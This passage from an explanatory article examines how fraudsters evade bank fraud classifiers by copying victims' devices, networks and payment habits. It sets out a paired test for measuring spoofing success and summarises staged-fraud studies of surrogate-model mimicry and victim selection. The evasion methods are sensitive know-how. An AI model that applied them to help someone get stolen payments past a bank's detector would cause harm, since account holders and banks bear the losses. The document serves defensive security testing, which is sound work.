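Logistic regression, another common classifier, can correct for some of this double counting by giving each sign a weight learned from the data. But it still adds the signs together, so a familiar device subtracts the same amount whatever the payload. In a tree ensemble, which combines the results of many decision trees, the effect of a familiar device can depend on the payload. Each tree puts a payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the outcome of one test determines the next. The random forests that Carminati and colleagues trained in 2020 contained 100 to 500 trees with at most 8 or 14 tests in a row, and another of their ensembles allowed 20.

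A decision tree can help a spoofer a great deal if it tests identity first. In the original, independent example, 500 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Only about 18 of those frauds have a familiar device, a familiar network and a matching billing address, compared with about 79,000 legitimate payments. A tree that tests identity first sends all of these to one branch, where the fraud rate is 0.02%. If the tree stops there, it ignores the payload, so a €9,000 transfer to a stranger gets the same low score as a €20 phone bill. If the tree continues, it has only about 18 frauds from which to learn which payloads are suspicious in that branch.

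Trees can also make spoofing harder, because they can learn that a combination of features is suspicious even when each feature alone is not. An example is a large payment from a familiar device to a new recipient, minutes after another payment. A model that only adds up separate contributions from each feature can't represent this. But trees can learn it only if the training data contains enough correctly labeled frauds of this kind.

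In a tree ensemble, the effect of a copied device depends on the rest of the payment. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) found a related difficulty in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*. They trained several classifiers on a public dataset of card payments and calculated how much each input contributed to one transaction's score, using a standard method that measures contributions against a set of reference transactions. The explanations for naive Bayes and logistic regression stayed fairly consistent whether the reference set was all fraudulent or all genuine, but those for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks shifted more. A single transaction is weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to read a list of important inputs as a measure of how much copying each one would lower the score.

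Aggregated features make the inputs even more dependent on each other. Inputs such as "new network address" and "payments from this address in 30 days" come from the same raw value, so copying one address changes them together. Each tree in a random forest uses a random selection of inputs, so different trees may rely on different inputs derived from the same address, and their results are then not independent checks.

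Copying the address also keeps these inputs consistent. Someone who altered them one by one could easily produce an impossible combination, such as a new address with nine earlier payments. Carminati and colleagues cite such conflicts as one reason methods for fooling image classifiers don't transfer directly to banking. A spoofer avoids these conflicts because the bank computes every input itself.

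One of these inputs, the difference between the amount and the customer's average at that network address, may still count against the fraudster. If he copies her home network address, where she usually pays about €100, a transfer of €4,000 stands out, whereas an address she has never used has no average to compare it with.

### One model for all customers, or one for each

All the ratios so far describe the bank's customers as a group. A bank can instead build a separate model of each customer and score payments by how far they depart from her own habits. Banksealer, the system in Carminati and colleagues' 2018 study, does this without using any examples of fraud. For each attribute, it counts how often the customer has used each value and computes

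score = the sum of *w* × log(1 / *f*),

where *f* is the frequency of the payment's value divided by the frequency of her most common value, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Like naive Bayes, this adds up separate contributions and ignores correlations. In Banksealer, familiarity lowers the score by design, not because of anything past fraudsters did.

Suppose the customer made nine payments from home and two from work. Home has *f* = 1 and contributes log 1, or zero. Work has *f* = 2/9 and contributes 1.5 before weighting. A thief who copies her home address therefore keeps the address from raising the score, but can't offset an unfamiliar recipient, because no contribution can be negative. The recipient adds as much as it would have without the copied address. Banksealer then multiplies the score by the amount to rank payments for its analysts, so a large theft with even one odd attribute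 can still rank near the top.

The alternative is to pool everyone's payments into one set of counts. The 2018 data contained about 719,000 transfers by 93,000 customers. Nine payments from one home address are a tiny share of that total, so copying the address should help a thief little. He also doesn't need to copy it, because most customers pay from a domestic connection to a domestic account, and any thief who does the same looks ordinary.

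An impostor therefore has to match more to fool a per-customer model. Carminati and colleagues make the same point about an attacker who wants to keep his payments below the alarm level. He can work out a pooled model's limits once and reuse them on every victim, but he has to work out the limits of per-customer models for each victim or small group. In their tests, the per-customer version also caught more of the staged frauds in most scenarios. A stolen profile reduces this advantage because it supplies many of one customer's identity attributes in a single purchase, though it may not include her usual payment amounts or her network.

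Many classifiers, including most of those in the 2020 study, mix the two approaches. Their inputs compare each payment with the customer's own history, but the model learns from everyone's payments how much weight to give a mismatch. An impostor therefore has to match the customer's own values, but a mismatch raises the fraud score by the same average amount whether the customer has used one laptop for six years or changes devices every month.

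A per-customer model that fits a customer's past too closely raises an alarm whenever she buys a phone or moves house. Banksealer reduces this problem by treating a value that is new to her as less suspicious if it is common among other customers. This helps an honest customer and a thief equally when either uses a new domestic network. Freeman and colleagues take a similar approach to logins. When a member uses an unknown IP address, their model falls back on how often she has used the same internet provider or, failing that, the same country. A thief who can't get her exact address can therefore still look less suspicious by using one from her usual provider or country.

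Customers with little history are harder to protect. Banksealer scores their payments against their own few transactions and those of the most similar customers, matched on attributes such as average amount and number of foreign payments. For a brand-new customer, it uses the transactions of all customers. In both cases, an impostor only has to resemble a typical customer in the comparison group, rather than the particular customer being impersonated. Freeman and colleagues excluded accounts with no recent login from their data because their model isn't designed to protect such accounts.

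A thief hardly needs to spoof a customer whose account is new, because the bank hasn't yet seen most of that customer's devices. Suppose a new device appears in 40% of legitimate payments during an account's first weeks, instead of the usual 4%. If the rate in fraud stays at 80%, the ratio of the fraud rate to the legitimate rate drops from 20 to 2. A classifier that adjusts for account age will then barely raise the fraud score when the thief uses his own laptop. One that still applies the ratio of 20 will catch him, but it will also flag many legitimate new customers.

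## How does a security assessment measure susceptibility to spoofing?

To measure how much spoofing helps a fraudster, a tester takes real frauds, changes them to look as if they came from the victim, and scores them again. The test is needed because a real classifier with hundreds of trees has no table, like the one in the invented example, that shows how much a copied device lowers the score. The effect of a familiar device differs from one payment to the next. The result depends heavily on what kind of fraudster the tester assumes, so the tester has to write down that assumption first.

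### The threat model

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. Without one, a result like "70% of frauds got through" means little, because almost any classifier fails against someone who knows everything about it and can change every input.

In their 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues classified attackers' goals using a scheme adapted from general research on attacks against machine learning. An attacker may want to make the detector unreliable, make it unusable for customers and analysts, or extract confidential data from it. A spoofer has the narrower goal of making one fraud pass as legitimate. He may target a particular customer or any customer whose data he has, and the tester should choose victims to match. A random sample of customers suits a spoofer who takes whichever customer he has data on, while one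 who pursues a particular customer probably prefers someone with a large balance and a long history.

Carminati and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the victim's past transactions. They added the last item because an attacker can't compute aggregated features without it. Their four settings combine these items as follows.

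| Setting | Bank's training data | Features | Algorithm and parameters | Victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No, but has other bank data | No | No | One month |
| Black-box with data | Yes | No | No | Full |
| Gray-box | No, but has other bank data | Yes | No | One month |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |

The white-box attacker might be an intern who has collected everything at the bank, which is unlikely but gives the tester a worst case. In all four settings, the attacker trains his own copy of the classifier, called a surrogate model. He runs candidate payments through the surrogate and sends only those it accepts.

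A spoofer can work without knowing anything about the classifier, and he may know a great deal about the victim. But a banking app's transaction history normally shows amounts and recipients, not the devices and network addresses the victim used. A threat model for spoofing therefore also needs to list which of the victim's identity attributes the spoofer has and when he obtained them.

Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Carminati and colleagues assume that he has a set of bank transactions for training the surrogate, can observe the victim's payments and balance, and can make payments in her name. They consider the transaction data the hardest of these to get. A spoofer who builds no surrogate doesn't need that data, so the tester should instead record, for each identity attribute, whether the spoofer can copy it exactly, get close (say, an address in the same city) or not copy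 it at all.

The attacker's budget limits both money and attempts, since a bank that notices one fraud may block the account. In an example of a completed threat model, the fraudster wants to move up to €5,000 from any customer to an account he controls. He knows nothing about the classifier. He has the customer's login and browser details, at most two weeks old, and an internet connection in her city, but not her IP address. He can spend €50 per victim and expects one attempt. A careful tester would also run a harsher version, in which the fraudster works through malware on the customer's laptop.

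### A paired test

The test below combines parts from several publications, none of which describes the whole test. It most closely resembles the login experiment by Lin and colleagues, who tried the same password from a second laptop that presented the first laptop's fingerprint.

Carminati and colleagues came close to comparing the same payment theft committed from the thief's own device and through malware on the victim's. They staged both kinds of theft and varied the total amount, the number of payments and the duration for each. But they chose victims at random and used these frauds to train classifiers, so they didn't make that direct comparison.

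Commercial testers use similar methods. The security company HiddenLayer (2024) describes an assessment it did for a payment firm with more than 50 million users. It says the aim was to find the features an attacker could influence, then change as few of them as possible to switch the model's classification of an input from fraudulent to legitimate. The company published no measured results, and its account also advertises its services.

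The paired test has six steps.

1. Freeze the classifier and its alarm threshold. Use payments made after the training period, as Carminati and colleagues did when they trained on October to January and attacked February.
2. Collect confirmed frauds that the classifier flags. Leave out scams in which the customer paid, and frauds that already came from her own device and address, because they leave nothing to replace.
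3. For each fraud, look up the victim's identity attributes as they stood just before it. Take them from a single genuine session, so that the device, browser and network belong together.
4. Write the chosen attributes into the raw record. Leave the recipient, amount and time alone.
5. Recompute every aggregated feature from the raw records.
6. Score the payment again and compare the result with the same threshold.

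The assessment compares each fraud with itself before and after spoofing, keeping the payload the same. The result is therefore unaffected by differences between payloads, such as a €9,000 transfer abroad being more suspicious than a €50 purchase.

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. Take the customer with eleven payments in the last thirty days, nine of them from home, and suppose that those nine averaged €100. A thief sends €4,000 to his own account and, a little later, another €4,000 to the same account. If the first payment goes through, the classifier receives these values:

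| Feature | 1st payment, thief's address | 1st payment, her address | 2nd payment, thief's address | 2nd payment, her address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network address | Yes | No | No | No |
| Earlier payments from this address | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean amount at this address | None | €100 | €4,000 | €490 |
| Distance from that mean | None | €3,900 | €0 | €3,510 |
| New recipient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
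| All payments in 30 days | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The first fraud changes the classifier's inputs for the second, even when the thief copies nothing. His own address is no longer new, and the average payment for that address is now €4,000. The tester must therefore replay a series of frauds in order, with the earlier ones in their spoofed form. Otherwise the inputs for the second payment will reflect the original first fraud instead of the spoofed one.

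Editing the finished feature table instead of the raw records can produce the impossible combinations described earlier. It also implies a different threat model, since Carminati and colleagues treat direct changes to aggregated values as the work of an insider who can inject them into the bank's systems.

Some aggregates also draw on data from outside the customer's history. If the bank counts past frauds for each device, the tester has to look up the count for the victim's device and use it in place of the count for the thief's device.

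### The spoofing success rate

The main result is the share of flagged frauds that pass once they carry the victim's attributes. In the notation used earlier, with *i* for the thief's identity attributes, *i\** for the victim's, *b* for behaviour, *p* for payload and τ for the alarm threshold,

spoofing success rate = (number of frauds with *s*(*i*, *b*, *p*) > τ and *s*(*i\**, *b*, *p*) ≤ τ) / (number of frauds with *s*(*i*, *b*, *p*) > τ).

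Suppose that the classifier flags 200 frauds in their original form and that 140 of them pass after the replacement. The rate is 140/200, or 70%. Because 200 frauds are only a sample, the tester should also give a confidence interval. One common choice, the Wilson interval, is

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of frauds and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 63% to 76%. With 14 passes out of 20 the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would stretch from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to tell a bad classifier from a mediocre one.

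The formula assumes that the frauds are independent, and frauds against the same customer usually aren't. If the 200 frauds came from 40 victims, five each, and the outcomes for one victim had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 67 independent frauds. The interval would then be roughly 58% to 80%. If there are enough victims, the simplest remedy is to use one fraud from each.

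The success rate leaves out the frauds that the classifier missed from the start. A tester who replaces the attributes in those too gets a fuller picture. Suppose there were 250 frauds in all:

| | Flagged after replacement | Passed after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in original form | 60 | 140 |
| Passed in original form | 4 | 46 |

In four cases the copying led the classifier to catch a fraud it had previously missed, perhaps because the amount was far above what the customer usually spends from home. The evasion rate, which counts every attempted fraud, rises from 50 of 250 (20%) to 186 of 250 (74%). It measures something different from the 70% success rate, but readers can easily confuse the two because the numbers are close.

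Pass or fail is also a coarse measure. At a threshold of 5%, a fraud whose score drops from 99% to 5.1% still counts as caught, though a small change in the transaction amount might bring it below the threshold. Recording how far each replacement lowers the log-odds, which Dalvi and colleagues call its gain, shows how many of the 60 remaining frauds nearly escaped detection.

### Controls

The tester should first replace each fraud's attributes with their existing values and run all six steps. Every score should stay exactly the same. If any score changes, the recomputation differs from what the bank's live system does, and the tester can't separate the effect of spoofing from the effect of a programming error.

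The next control replaces one group of attributes at a time and then tries combinations. Three groups give seven combinations to test, and five groups give 31. Another repeats the replacements with the values of a randomly chosen customer instead of the victim's. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Attributes replaced | Pass with victim's values | Pass with a random customer's values |
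|---|---|---|
| Device | 14% | 6% |
| Network | 11% | 7% |
| Device and network | 58% | 12% |
| Device, network and billing address | 70% | 15% |

Copying only the device or only the network achieves little here, because the signal that wasn't copied still keeps most frauds above the threshold. Copying both lets 58% through, far more than the 25% expected from adding the separate effects. A tester who copied only one signal at a time would have concluded that the classifier was fairly safe.

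The random customer's values are ordinary, but the victim has never used them. They let 15% of the frauds pass, so an ordinary laptop and connection are enough for those. The other 55 percentage points depend on having the victim's own values. If the two columns were equal, the classifier would be checking whether a device looks normal instead of whether it is the victim's, and a thief would have no reason to buy a stolen profile. However, the random customer's device now appears on two accounts, which some systems treat as a sign of a fraud ring. That would lower the figures in the right-hand column for a reason unrelated to the victim.

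A tester should compare classifiers at the same false positive rate, with each threshold set before the test. Otherwise, a classifier that flags 3% of genuine payments will look harder to spoof than one that flags 0.84%, simply because its threshold is lower. With a fixed number of alerts, such as the top 1% that Carminati and colleagues flagged, the threshold depends on the other payments that month. When spoofed frauds fall in the ranking, other payments take their place and the threshold drops a little.

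Even at equal false positive rates, the spoofing success rates of two classifiers may be calculated from different sets of frauds. A weak classifier might flag only the most blatant thefts, with payloads so suspicious that it would still flag them however much the spoofer copied, so its spoofing success rate would be low. Comparing the two classifiers on frauds that both flag avoids this problem, as does reporting the evasion rate too.

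Finally, the tester has to exclude impossible combinations, such as a phone app reporting a desktop browser, a device that the customer bought after the fraud, or a copied answer from a chip card. Unlikely combinations should stay in, because a good classifier may detect them and the test should count that. For example, the victim's phone may have been abroad ten minutes before a payment from her home connection. The tester should also report the number of exclusions. Carminati and colleagues left out customers with fewer than five transactions, which is sensible when the attack needs a transaction history, but this removes new customers, whom a classifier protects least.

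### Measures for a whole attack

Thieves who get into an account often make several payments, so the outcome of a single payment doesn't show how the whole attack ends. Carminati and colleagues define four measures for the whole attack. Let *N* be the number of victims, *F* the number of frauds planned against each and *K* the amount of each fraud. The attacker sends only the frauds that his surrogate lets through. For victim *n*, let *X* be the number he sends and *Y* the number of those that the bank's classifier also lets through.

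| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Injection rate | Share of planned frauds that the attacker sends | Average of *X*/*F* over all victims |
| Evasion rate | Share of the frauds sent that the classifier lets through | Average of *Y*/*X* over all victims |
| Attack detection rate | Share of attacks in which the classifier flags at least one fraud | Number of victims with *Y* < *X*, divided by *N* |
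| Money stolen | Total value of the frauds let through | Sum of *Y* × *K* over all victims |

The third formula follows the researchers' verbal definition because their printed formula doesn't give a share. It gives the average number of flagged frauds per victim, which can exceed one.

The injection rate matters because a cautious attacker can raise his evasion rate by sending fewer payments. If he sends only the one payment in twenty that he is sure about, he may evade every time but steal very little. A plain spoofer with no surrogate sends every payment, so his injection rate is 100%.

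The evasion rate per payment and the detection rate per attack can both be high. Suppose a thief makes twenty payments from one account, and each has an independent 90% chance of passing. The chance that all twenty pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the classifier detects about 88% of such attacks. With five payments, it detects only about 41%. A bank that can block an account after one alert should care more about the attack detection rate than the evasion rate.

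The assessment should also be careful with its estimate of the money stolen, because the formula counts payments that pass after the first alert as well as those before it. In the example, the formula gives an average of €45,000, but the thief gets only about €19,800 if the bank blocks the account at the first flagged payment.

None of these four measures includes what the attacker spends. Cost per success, the attacker's total spending divided by the number of frauds that get through, fits Dalvi and colleagues' idea that he attacks only when it pays. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *m* the extra loss when an attempt fails and *e* the evasion rate. Then

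cost per success = (*c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*) / *e*.

A tester who compares the cost of fraud with and without spoofing has to include the cost of failure. Suppose, using invented prices, that a stolen login costs €10 and gives an evasion rate of 20%, while a login with a full profile and a suitable connection costs €40 and gives 74.4%, as in the table of 250 frauds. If a failure costs nothing more, the thief pays €50 per success without spoofing and about €54 with it. But when a payment is flagged, he may also lose the account that was due to receive the money. If replacing that account costs €200, each success costs him €850 without spoofing and about €123 with it.

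### What an offline test leaves out

The paired test scores database records offline, with no login or phone call to the customer, so frauds that would have failed at login still count as successes. The test also copies every value perfectly, whereas a stolen profile goes out of date. A tester can imitate an outdated profile by using the victim's attributes from a month earlier.

The effect of analysts is harder to predict. If the classifier scores payments only after they have gone through, an alert may not prevent the loss. An investigator who phones the customer will probably discover the fraud even if the spoofing is perfect, but one who only looks at the screen sees a familiar device on a familiar network and may close the case.

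Other omissions make the classifier look better than it is. Most thieves in the sample hadn't copied the victim's attributes, and they chose their amounts and timing accordingly. A thief who knows that he looks like the customer might choose differently, and one who searches for the change that best fools the classifier may do better than plain substitution. The sample also lacks unreported frauds, and good spoofs are probably more common among those.

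A bank could close part of the gap with a live exercise on the production system, in which testers attack the accounts of employees who have agreed to it. This would include the login checks and the analysts, but it would yield perhaps 20 attempts instead of 200, with an interval as wide as the one from 48% to 85%.

### Who asks for such tests

In June 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a guide for testing AI in banks and insurers. BSI says the catalogue offers practical criteria, suggests test methods and tools, and supports the implementation of the EU's AI Act. The consultancy d-fine, in a publication of the same title, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, where a bank could file a paired test.

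Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has pointed to the need for adversarial testing that simulates evasion and poisoning attacks, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. A test of identity spoofing would fit that description.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition distinguishes evasion from poisoning and from attacks on privacy, and describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Carminati and colleagues do. Testers who use its terms make their results easier to compare, but the taxonomy doesn't require banks to test anything.

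The EU AI Act imposes obligations mostly on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match this requirement with what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately altered inputs. They also point out that Article 15 requires accuracy but doesn't clarify what role it plays in measuring robustness or security. Even a provider bound by the article therefore can't tell from its text whether high accuracy counts as evidence of resistance to attack.

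The article generally doesn't apply to transaction fraud classifiers. The high-risk list in Annex III (European Union, 2024) includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A classifier that only scores payments doesn't rate anyone's credit, so it would fall outside that entry even without the exception. Recital 58, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, supports the same exception for fraud detection that EU law provides for in financial services.

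Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. The system then stays exempt even if someone later uses its output in a credit assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems against money laundering, but these are outside the entry anyway unless they also serve to assess credit. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

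The EU AI Act treats fraud detection in public benefits more strictly than fraud detection in banking, although both can delay a payment that someone depends on. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes a system that looks for signs of fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk because a flag can delay or block such a payment.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also changed the dates (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems tied to regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.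 A bank that combined fraud detection and credit scoring in one system, mainly for credit, would therefore have no duty under Article 15 to show resistance to spoofing before December 2027, and possibly none afterwards if the system was already in use.

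## What did staged frauds on real bank data show?

The closest published experiment to the paired test is in a 2018 study by Carminati and colleagues. Their system, Banksealer, caught 91% of staged thefts when the thief paid from his own computer, but only 45% when malware made the payment from the victim's. The two kinds of theft differed in more than the address, so copied identity attributes may explain only part of the drop.

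### The same theft from two computers

The study uses transfers that customers of a large Italian bank made between December 2012 and August 2013. Banksealer built customer profiles from seven months of payments, and the researchers tested it on the last month. The bank knew of no frauds in the data, so its staff helped design some based on attacks they had seen. The researchers added these to the accounts of randomly chosen customers until the frauds made up about 1% of payments. A fraud counted as caught if Banksealer ranked it in the top 1%. The researchers ran each test 30 times and averaged the results.

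In one kind of fraud, a thief steals the customer's login and one-time password and makes a payment from his own computer at a random time. In the other, malware makes a payment from the customer's computer within ten minutes of a genuine one. Both kinds send between €10,000 and €50,000 to the thief's account. The table gives the recall for each kind.

| Payment comes from | Recipient's account | Customers with enough history | All customers | One pooled model |
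|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's computer, foreign address | Foreign | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Thief's computer, Italian address | Foreign | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Victim's computer | Foreign | 81% | 69% | 77% |
| Thief's computer, foreign address | Italian | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Thief's computer, Italian address | Italian | 91% | 79% | 77% |
| Victim's computer | Italian | 45% | 30% | 18% |

The first two columns of results come from the version of Banksealer that profiles each customer separately. With an Italian recipient, a thief would have gained nothing by using a proxy to switch from a foreign IP address to an Italian one, since recall was 90% with the foreign address and 91% with the Italian one. Paying from the victim's computer raised the share of missed thefts from 9% to 55%. Accuracy was 99% in both cases because genuine payments made up 99% of the data.

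A suspicious recipient limited the damage. When the money went abroad, recall fell by 17 percentage points instead of 46.

Banksealer performed worse on customers with little transaction history in every row of the results table. When the researchers included these customers, it caught only 30% of the fraudulent transfers made from the victim's computer to an Italian account.

### What else changed along with the address

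Timing is the main complication. Banksealer counts how often each customer pays in each block of the day, such as midnight to six in the morning. About a quarter of randomly timed thefts would fall in that block, when few people pay bills. A theft within ten minutes of a genuine payment nearly always falls in a block the customer uses. The malware therefore copied the customer's payment times as well as her address and network.

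The study also describes the hijack in two ways, as an extra payment made shortly after a real one and as a real payment that the malware redirects. A redirected payment would not change the customer's number of payments, which removes another possible warning sign.

Timing probably accounts for a good deal of the pooled model's fall in recall, from 77% to 18%. This model keeps one set of counts for all customers, so it can't distinguish a customer's own address from another customer's. If the fall in recall came mainly from matching the customer to her address, it should have been smaller in the pooled model, but it was larger. The address may still account for some of the fall, because a pooled model can distinguish an address the bank has seen before from a completely new one.

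Two more runs would have separated the effect of timing from that of address and network, one with malware paying at a random hour and one with the thief paying from his own computer minutes after the customer. Without them, the 46 points combine all three effects.

### Adding the customer's habits

Carminati and colleagues also staged a fraud in which a thief makes a small payment during working hours every day for a month. When Banksealer judged these payments one at a time, it caught between 35% and 41% of those sent to Italian accounts. Recall rose to between 68% and 74% when it also used a temporal profile, which tracks a customer's total spending and number of payments over time. To avoid detection, a thief therefore has to keep these totals from looking unusual, as well as each payment.

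The mimicry attack in the same study does this. The malware again pays from the victim's address and network, so the identity attributes are already hers. The attacker also knows how Banksealer works, builds his own copy of its profiles from a month of payments, and uses an optimisation program to choose the amounts and times. The program solves this problem:

maximise the sum of *a*(*t*) over all fraudulent payments *t*, subject to *a*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) ≤ *R*.

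Here *a* is the amount, *h* is Banksealer's anomaly score and *R* is the highest risk score that the attacker will accept. In one version he aims to keep every payment in the lower half of the bank's ranking, and in another, in the lower three-quarters. The total amount and the daily and monthly numbers of payments must also each stay within the customer's average plus one standard deviation.

| Share of the ranking that analysts review | Recall, customers with enough history | Recall, all customers |
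|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19% to 20% | 5% to 8% |
| Top 5% | 100% | 30% to 43% |
| Top 11% | 100% | 100% |

At the usual 1% cutoff, recall against this attack was roughly half the 45% for the simpler hijack. The attacker aimed to place his payments in the lower half or three-quarters of the ranking, but every payment from a customer with enough history landed in the top 5%. One likely reason is that he worked from one month of payments while the bank used seven. He also couldn't make his own account a familiar recipient.

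Whether the bank catches the fraudster then depends on how many payments its analysts can review. The top 5% was about 3,000 payments, and analysts would have to check all of them to find roughly 100 frauds. The researchers were told that a bank's team can review between 1% and 5% of payments, so a well-staffed bank might be able to check them all.

The attacker's caution also cut his takings about a hundredfold, because in these tests he sent only 1% of the payments his program had generated. When he sent all of them, around 10,000, between 82% and 90% of the alerts in the top 1% were real frauds (again for customers with enough history). Most of the fraudulent payments still ranked below the top 1%, but analysts who found fraud in so many alerts would have known that something was wrong.

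The researchers knew of no banking Trojan at the time that could carry out this attack, and they thought the system's settings would be harder for an attacker to estimate than the customer's history.

### Six detectors and an attacker with a surrogate

Carminati and colleagues (2020) tested the attacker described earlier, who chooses only the amount and time of each payment and sends only those his surrogate model accepts. He connects from his own Italian address, not the victim's. The results therefore measure imitation of behaviour, aided by the surrogate model, rather than identity spoofing.

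The researchers attacked six detectors. Four were standard classifiers: a random forest, a neural network, logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The fifth, an active-learning system, picks out unusual payments for analysts to label and trains a random forest on those labels. The sixth was Banksealer.

In the black-box setting, the attacker's surrogate was a random forest trained on the same bank's payments from 2012 and 2013, while the bank's detectors used data from 2014 and 2015. The attacker tried three strategies, each with 1,600 planned frauds: twenty payments of €2,500 per victim, ten of €10,000, or five of €15,000. The results below follow that order.

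| Detector | Recall on validation data | Evasion rate | Share of attacks with at least one alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
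| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

Recall on the ordinary staged frauds revealed little about how the detectors differed under attack. The random forest caught 96.2% of those frauds but let through about 60% of the payments that the attacker sent. XGBoost had almost the same recall and let through at least 80%. The active-learning system and the neural network also had similar recall, but when the attacker used twenty small payments, the active-learning system let through 54% and the neural network 85%.

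Recall still gave some indication of how hard a detector was to evade. The random forest had the highest recall and was one of the two hardest detectors to evade under every strategy, while logistic regression did badly on both measures. But six detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

Banksealer's 11.5% is far below the 45% to 91% of the earlier study. In 2020 the researchers kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which mainly treated payments from abroad as suspicious. The staged frauds also differed, and the choice of frauds can evidently make the same system look good or hopeless. One example splits a €10,000 theft into 24 payments of about €417, whereas every theft in the two-computer comparison was at least €10,000.

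Banksealer was also the only detector that sometimes caught a larger share of the attacker's payments than of the validation frauds. It multiplies its anomaly score by the payment amount, which probably explains why its evasion rate fell as the payments grew. The active-learning system's evasion rate rose with payment size, perhaps because twenty smaller payments raise a customer's counts more than five larger ones do.

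### What the surrogate contributed

The surrogate accepted between 50% and 70% of the planned payments, and the evasion rates were calculated only on those. Multiplying the two rates for the random forest shows that about 30% to 43% of all planned payments got through. A thief who had no surrogate and sent every payment should have got at least about that share through, but probably less than 60%.

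According to *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), surrogate attacks are extremely hard to apply to card fraud because they need labelled transaction data. Mimicry needs only genuine payments, which make up most of almost any random sample of transactions.

Knowing more helped the attacker surprisingly little unless he knew everything about the detector. Against the random forest, an attacker with the bank's own training data had an evasion rate of 57% to 59%, and one who knew the detector's features had 52% to 65%. The white-box attacker reached 100% against every detector because his surrogate was an exact copy, so he sent only payments that he knew would pass. Because of this caution, he stole slightly less from the bank with the random forest than the black-box attacker did, €7.7 million compared with €8.1 million, using five payments of €15,000 per victim.

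For the random forest, the reported sum stolen is lower than the rates imply. With twenty payments per victim, the attacker planned to steal €4 million. The rates imply that about €1.5 million got through, but the study reports €650,000. For logistic regression, which raised almost no alerts, the implied and reported sums are both about €2.3 million. The researchers may have stopped counting a victim's losses once a detector flagged the account, although their formula doesn't include that rule. The gap could also come from averaging the rates over victims, since some had only a few payments sent in their name.

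Carminati and colleagues also tried three standard methods for fooling image classifiers, assuming an insider who could edit the aggregated features directly. Two of the methods got at least 98% of the altered frauds past a neural network, but only 16% of those frauds also got past a random forest trained on the same data. So a method that almost always fools the attacker's own model can fail against the bank's, even when the attacker has access that no outside thief would have.

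### Which customers are easiest to imitate

The 2020 results suggest that some victims were much easier to defraud than others. With the twenty-payment strategy, the attacker sent about twelve payments per victim on average. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing the random forest, all twelve would pass in fewer than one attack in 200, but 7% of attacks raised no alert. Part of the difference comes from victims for whom the surrogate accepted only one or two payments, but attacks on certain customers probably also succeeded more often.

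*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could identify such customers in advance. It used purchases made on an online shopping platform from 2010 to 2012, limited to the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases.

The attacker first watches a group of accounts he has compromised. He trains a surrogate fraud detector on those customers' purchases, inserts fake purchases into their histories, and records how much money he could steal from each customer without the surrogate detecting it. He then trains a second model to predict that amount from a summary of the customer's habits. Finally, he ranks new customers by their predicted amounts and attacks the top 100.

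The main target was a one-class support vector machine, a detector that learns the boundary of normal behaviour without any examples of fraud. In the results below, the attacker had watched 1,921 customers and predicted the sums with a random forest.

| How the attacker chose each purchase | Undetected, random customers | Undetected, chosen customers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 38% |
| Amount set to the customer's predicted next purchase | 36% | 58% |
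| Optimised to delay detection | 93% | 98% to 99% |

Choosing the customer helped most when the fraud itself was crude. Attackers who made random purchases stole an average of €574 from chosen customers, compared with €215 from others. Attackers who could already optimise their purchases gained little more by choosing the customer. Choosing also took fairly little preparation, since a week of watching made the predictions about as accurate as they would get.

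Scores tended to be higher for customers with larger average purchases, longer gaps between purchases and more varied amounts. This is plausible, because a detector has trouble recognising an unusual purchase by someone who buys rarely and spends erratically. However, the link with average amount may arise partly because the score measures money stolen rather than the chance of detection.

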